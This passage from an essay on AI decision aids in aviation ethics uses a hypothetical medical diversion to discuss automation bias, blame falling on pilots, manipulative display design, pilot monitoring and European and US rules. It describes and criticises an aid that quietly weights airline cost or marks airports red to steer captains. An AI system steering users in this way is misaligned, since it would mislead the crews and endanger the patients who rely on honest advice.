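In the medical case, suppose the airline's formula gives cost a weight of 30 percent, the captain lands at C and the patient dies on the way to hospital. An inquiry finds that the captain could have opened a page of hospital details but didn't. It recommends more training, and the airline keeps using the same formula.

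Aviation professionals may not want the person using an AI to carry most of the blame. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports a survey of 231 of them by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. Respondents assigned the most responsibility to the organisation that deploys the AI (34 percent) and the least to the person who uses it (13 percent). For accountability, the figures were 39 and 6 percent. However, the question described a hypothetical case of working with AI in air traffic control, and about three quarters of the respondents worked directly with AI. They were also judging where responsibility should lie, which may not be where it ends up after an accident.

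Elish's idea is a warning about a general tendency, and it can't settle who is to blame in a particular case. A captain who ignored a clear notice that the heart unit was closed would deserve some of the blame. Official investigations also sometimes look beyond the crew. The BFU listed contradictory rules among the causes of the Überlingen collision, and the US safety board criticised how Boeing had tested the 737 MAX.

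### Who understands the system?

Accounts of *meaningful human control* require more than a person who can press a button. In an influential version, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions. The first, *tracking*, is that the system must respond to the relevant human reasons. The second, *tracing*, is that the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who designs or uses the system and who understands what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

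Suppose a doctor on board decides that the patient is having a stroke rather than a heart attack, which gives the captain a reason to prefer a different hospital. If the aid offers only a button marked "medical emergency", its ranking will not change, so it fails the tracking condition. The condition is harder to apply when reasons compete, because an aid that puts C first is also responding to human reasons, in this case the airline's reasons for saving money. Somebody still has to decide which reasons should count in an emergency.

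The tracing condition can fail even when everyone involved is competent. The engineer understands the formula but not heart attacks, and the captain understands the flight but not the formula. A manager who set the cost weight two years ago may have forgotten about it. Naming one team, with a doctor and a pilot on it, to approve the weights and review every medical diversion would do much to fix this without requiring a new display. But the account doesn't specify how much the team must understand, and this could become a serious problem if a learned model replaced the formula.

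### When steering becomes manipulation

Every display influences its users to some degree, since even an alphabetical list puts one entry first. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES, 2025) points out that the effect of an AI's biases can vary with the format and framing of its recommendations. A designer therefore still influences the captain when the display shows only facts.

One test of a display feature is whether captains would still accept it if they knew exactly why it was there. Marking an airport red because the crosswind exceeds the aircraft's limit easily passes. If the airport is red because its landing fees are high, the feature fails, since it uses a danger signal to save the airline money. That would be manipulation even if every number on the screen were correct. Sorting airports by flight time passes if the display makes the order clear, although it could still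 be a poor choice for this patient.

The test doesn't catch honest mistakes, such as the red cells for slightly wet runways, which influenced some pilots who knew the runways were acceptable. Disclosure is therefore not enough. Designers also need to measure whether a highlight changes decisions when the highlighted fact shouldn't matter.

Jovchevski and colleagues would deliberately add friction. They discuss *reflection machines*, which prompt users to think about their reasons, and *defeaters*, which point to reasons for doubting the advice. In the medical case, "A's heart unit may be closed at night" would be a useful defeater. A box asking "Are you sure?" would probably achieve as little as the word "Verify" did in Skitka's experiment. Friction also delays the patient's care, so a prompt has to raise a doubt that could change the decision.

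### The case for firm advice

Patients can also die because nobody told the captain about a better airport. The objections to recommendations so far rest on the assumption that withholding one is the safe choice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that captains without an aid choose a clearly worse airport in 100 of every 1,000 medical diversions. A firm recommendation prevents 70 of these mistakes and causes 30 new ones, so 40 fewer patients go to the wrong place. A designer who withholds it out of respect for the captain's judgement leaves those 40 patients worse off. Captains have authority mainly to protect the people on board, so that authority is a weak reason to withhold advice that would protect them better. The students in Skitka's study also gave more correct responses overall with an imperfect aid than without one, even though it sometimes misled them.

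This argument is strong, but the 30 patients whom the aid harms are not the same people as the 70 it helps. If most of the 30 had strokes and the designers had considered only heart attacks, the harm would fall unfairly on stroke patients, and the average would not show it. The recommendation should also be compared with other designs, not just with a bare table. If adding a column for time to treatment prevented 60 mistakes and caused only 5, it would leave 55 fewer patients in the wrong place, compared with 40 fewer for the firm recommendation. Nobody has measured these numbers in real diversions.

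Firm advice is easiest to justify when time is short, the goal is clear and the aid has the relevant facts. If airport B would get the patient to treatment 38 minutes sooner and the weather is acceptable at both airports, the display should show this prominently. The Hamburg closure met none of these conditions because the pilots had time, several goals and no traffic data on the display.

### Calling a tired pilot the safeguard

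A designer may accept some bad rankings because the captain can catch them. Suppose the aid ranks the wrong airport first in 10 of 100 medical emergencies, and rested captains catch six of these mistakes, so four patients go to the wrong airport. If tired captains catch only three, the number rises to seven, and a safety case that relied on tests with rested captains would greatly underestimate the risk.

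These numbers are invented too, and the real effect could be in either direction, because tired people may check an aid more but do it less well. Designers need to test an aid with tired crews before relying on them to catch its mistakes.

It is unfair to blame people for failing to do what they could not do. A captain who knew before departure that they were unfit to fly and flew anyway bears some responsibility. The European Cockpit Association notes that EU duty-time rules give the commander authority to deal with fatigue. But a legal roster can still leave a crew tired, and a captain who becomes tired mid-flight can no longer decline the flight.

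The tired captain may still be the best safeguard on board, but that doesn't make it fair for the airline to treat the captain as the only one. Many airlines have doctors on the ground whom crews can call, and a doctor who is awake and hasn't seen the ranking could check the choice of hospital independently. An airline that relies on a tired captain instead should share the blame when that safeguard fails.

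### Watching pilots' eyes and brains

Monitoring could show when the captain is no longer a reliable safeguard. EASA's March 2024 concept paper, which is non-binding guidance, proposes that some AI systems should detect poor decisions in time-critical situations and help the user. It suggests that stress in the voice could reveal when someone is deciding too quickly. Eye trackers and electrodes could provide other signs.

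The first ethical problem is that drowsiness detectors make mistakes. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 pilots checked are dangerously drowsy, and a detector catches 80 percent of them but also flags 10 percent of the alert pilots. It would flag 40 drowsy pilots and 95 alert ones, so only about 30 percent of its warnings would be correct. That may be accurate enough for suggesting a rest or asking a colleague to take over, but it is far too inaccurate to justify disciplining a pilot.

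Besides fatigue, a brain recording might show signs of an illness that could end a pilot's career. An eye recording could show that the captain never looked at the hospital column, which would make negligence easier to prove. To judge negligence fairly, an inquiry would also need to know what was on the screen, how the aid had ranked the airports and which weights it had used. Recording only the pilot would worsen the "moral crumple zone", in which a person is blamed for the failures of a system they had limited control over.

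In the survey that Berlenga reports, monitoring a pilot's body to assess workload got the second-lowest overall rating of eight scenarios. Average trust was close to neutral, at 3.86 on a scale from 1 to 7. Respondents worried about privacy, their jobs, psychological effects and misuse of the data, and more than 90 percent wanted regulation.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association's demand that nobody use pilots' data for punishment or commercial gain. The association also wants use of the data to require specific collective consent. This makes sense because a pilot whose job depends on agreeing can't consent freely. But a collective agreement might bind a pilot who objects to wearing electrodes, so individual pilots should also be able to refuse.

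A more modest system could process the data on the aircraft, warn the crew before anyone else and delete the raw recordings after a normal flight. Researchers would then have less data to check whether the warnings were right. A volunteer programme could collect this data separately, without giving the airline access to individual results.

The EU AI Act bans AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under its preamble, fatigue is not an emotion, so the ban doesn't cover systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots, which the preamble lists as an example. The ban is more likely to apply to detecting stress in the voice, although the safety exception may cover it. Data protection law applies in both cases. In its concept paper, EASA asks developers to comply with that law and to tell users when a system records personal data.

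### What Europe requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. But Article 14 doesn't apply directly to AI in certified aircraft. Instead, Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into account when making certain aviation rules.

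EASA is still writing those rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, came out in November 2025 and sets general specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Ryan, comments closed in March 2026, and EASA's responses were still pending in September. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. According to Halldale, the framework would initially limit how critical an AI system's function can be and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which extends the guidance to systems that work with little or no human involvement.

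The 2024 concept paper gives the most concrete picture of what EASA may expect from displays, and the experiments support some of it better than the rest:

| What EASA asks for | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| Explanations that help users judge a decision, possibly including weights and trade-offs with cost | Mixed. Showing the cost weight would let the captain object to it, but explanations have not reliably helped people to catch errors |
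| Short explanations in urgent situations, with more detail on request | Fairly good for brevity. However, several DLR pilots forgot that they could open the details |
| Alternatives when the user's plan seems poor | Partial. This can't help when the user and the aid make the same mistake |
| No risk of overreliance | Poor. No tested display has come close to achieving this |

The last requirement cannot be met if taken literally. One of eight pilots chose Hanover without considering traffic even when the display showed only raw data. EASA separates acceptable reliance from overreliance by whether the user can oversee the system, and it wants tests to verify this. But the pilots in the false engine-fire flights could also check the warning, and they shut the engine down anyway. A better test would plant errors in the aid's output, count how many pilots catch them, and compare that number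 with a limit set in advance. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows that EASA planned to move overreliance from its ethics objectives to human factors, where such tests would fit well.

EASA also suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detailed explanations. They probably would, but their acceptance is a bad reason to leave out detail. In Parasuraman and Manzey's theory, people stop checking an aid once they have come to trust it, so they may be the users who most need to see any fact that contradicts it.

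EASA's more recent guidance fits the evidence better. In September, EASA (2026) told aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested asking whether the human can realistically do what is expected in normal and abnormal operations. For the medical aid, that would mean testing whether a tired captain with a radio call to answer notices that the heart unit is closed.

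### What the United States requires

The FAA excluded the ethical use of AI from its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, but it wants developers to address ethical issues that may affect safety. It intends to work within existing aviation rules and to treat AI as a tool. According to The Air Current, it has also prepared a broader framework for approving highly automated aircraft, whether or not they use AI.

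The roadmap warns against presenting AI as a person. Halldale's *Sorry Siri, Apologies Alexa, You Cannot Be a Virtual Co-Pilot* quotes the FAA's explanation that human names for assistants can obscure who is responsible. There is little evidence on this from pilots. In the small fighter-pilot study, giving drones different names made no clear difference to trust, but the FAA's concern is responsibility.

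Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports that designers must separate the responsibilities of people from the requirements for systems, and that designers are responsible for making systems meet those requirements. This gives pilots some protection against becoming a moral crumple zone, where they take the blame for failures they had little control over. But someone must also be responsible for the requirements themselves, because a system can meet a bad one. If an airline orders an aid that gives cost a weight of 30 percent, the aid can meet that specification and still send the patient to the wrong airport.

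The older certification rules are more specific about displays than the roadmap is. US and European rules for airliners require equipment built into the cockpit to give crews clear and usable information. They also restrict red and amber mainly to alerts, so that other uses don't weaken real warnings. The slightly wet runways near Hamburg are good evidence for that restriction. But an app on a tablet is not built into the aircraft and goes through a different approval process. None of these display rules limits how much weight an aid may give to cost when a passenger is having a heart attack.
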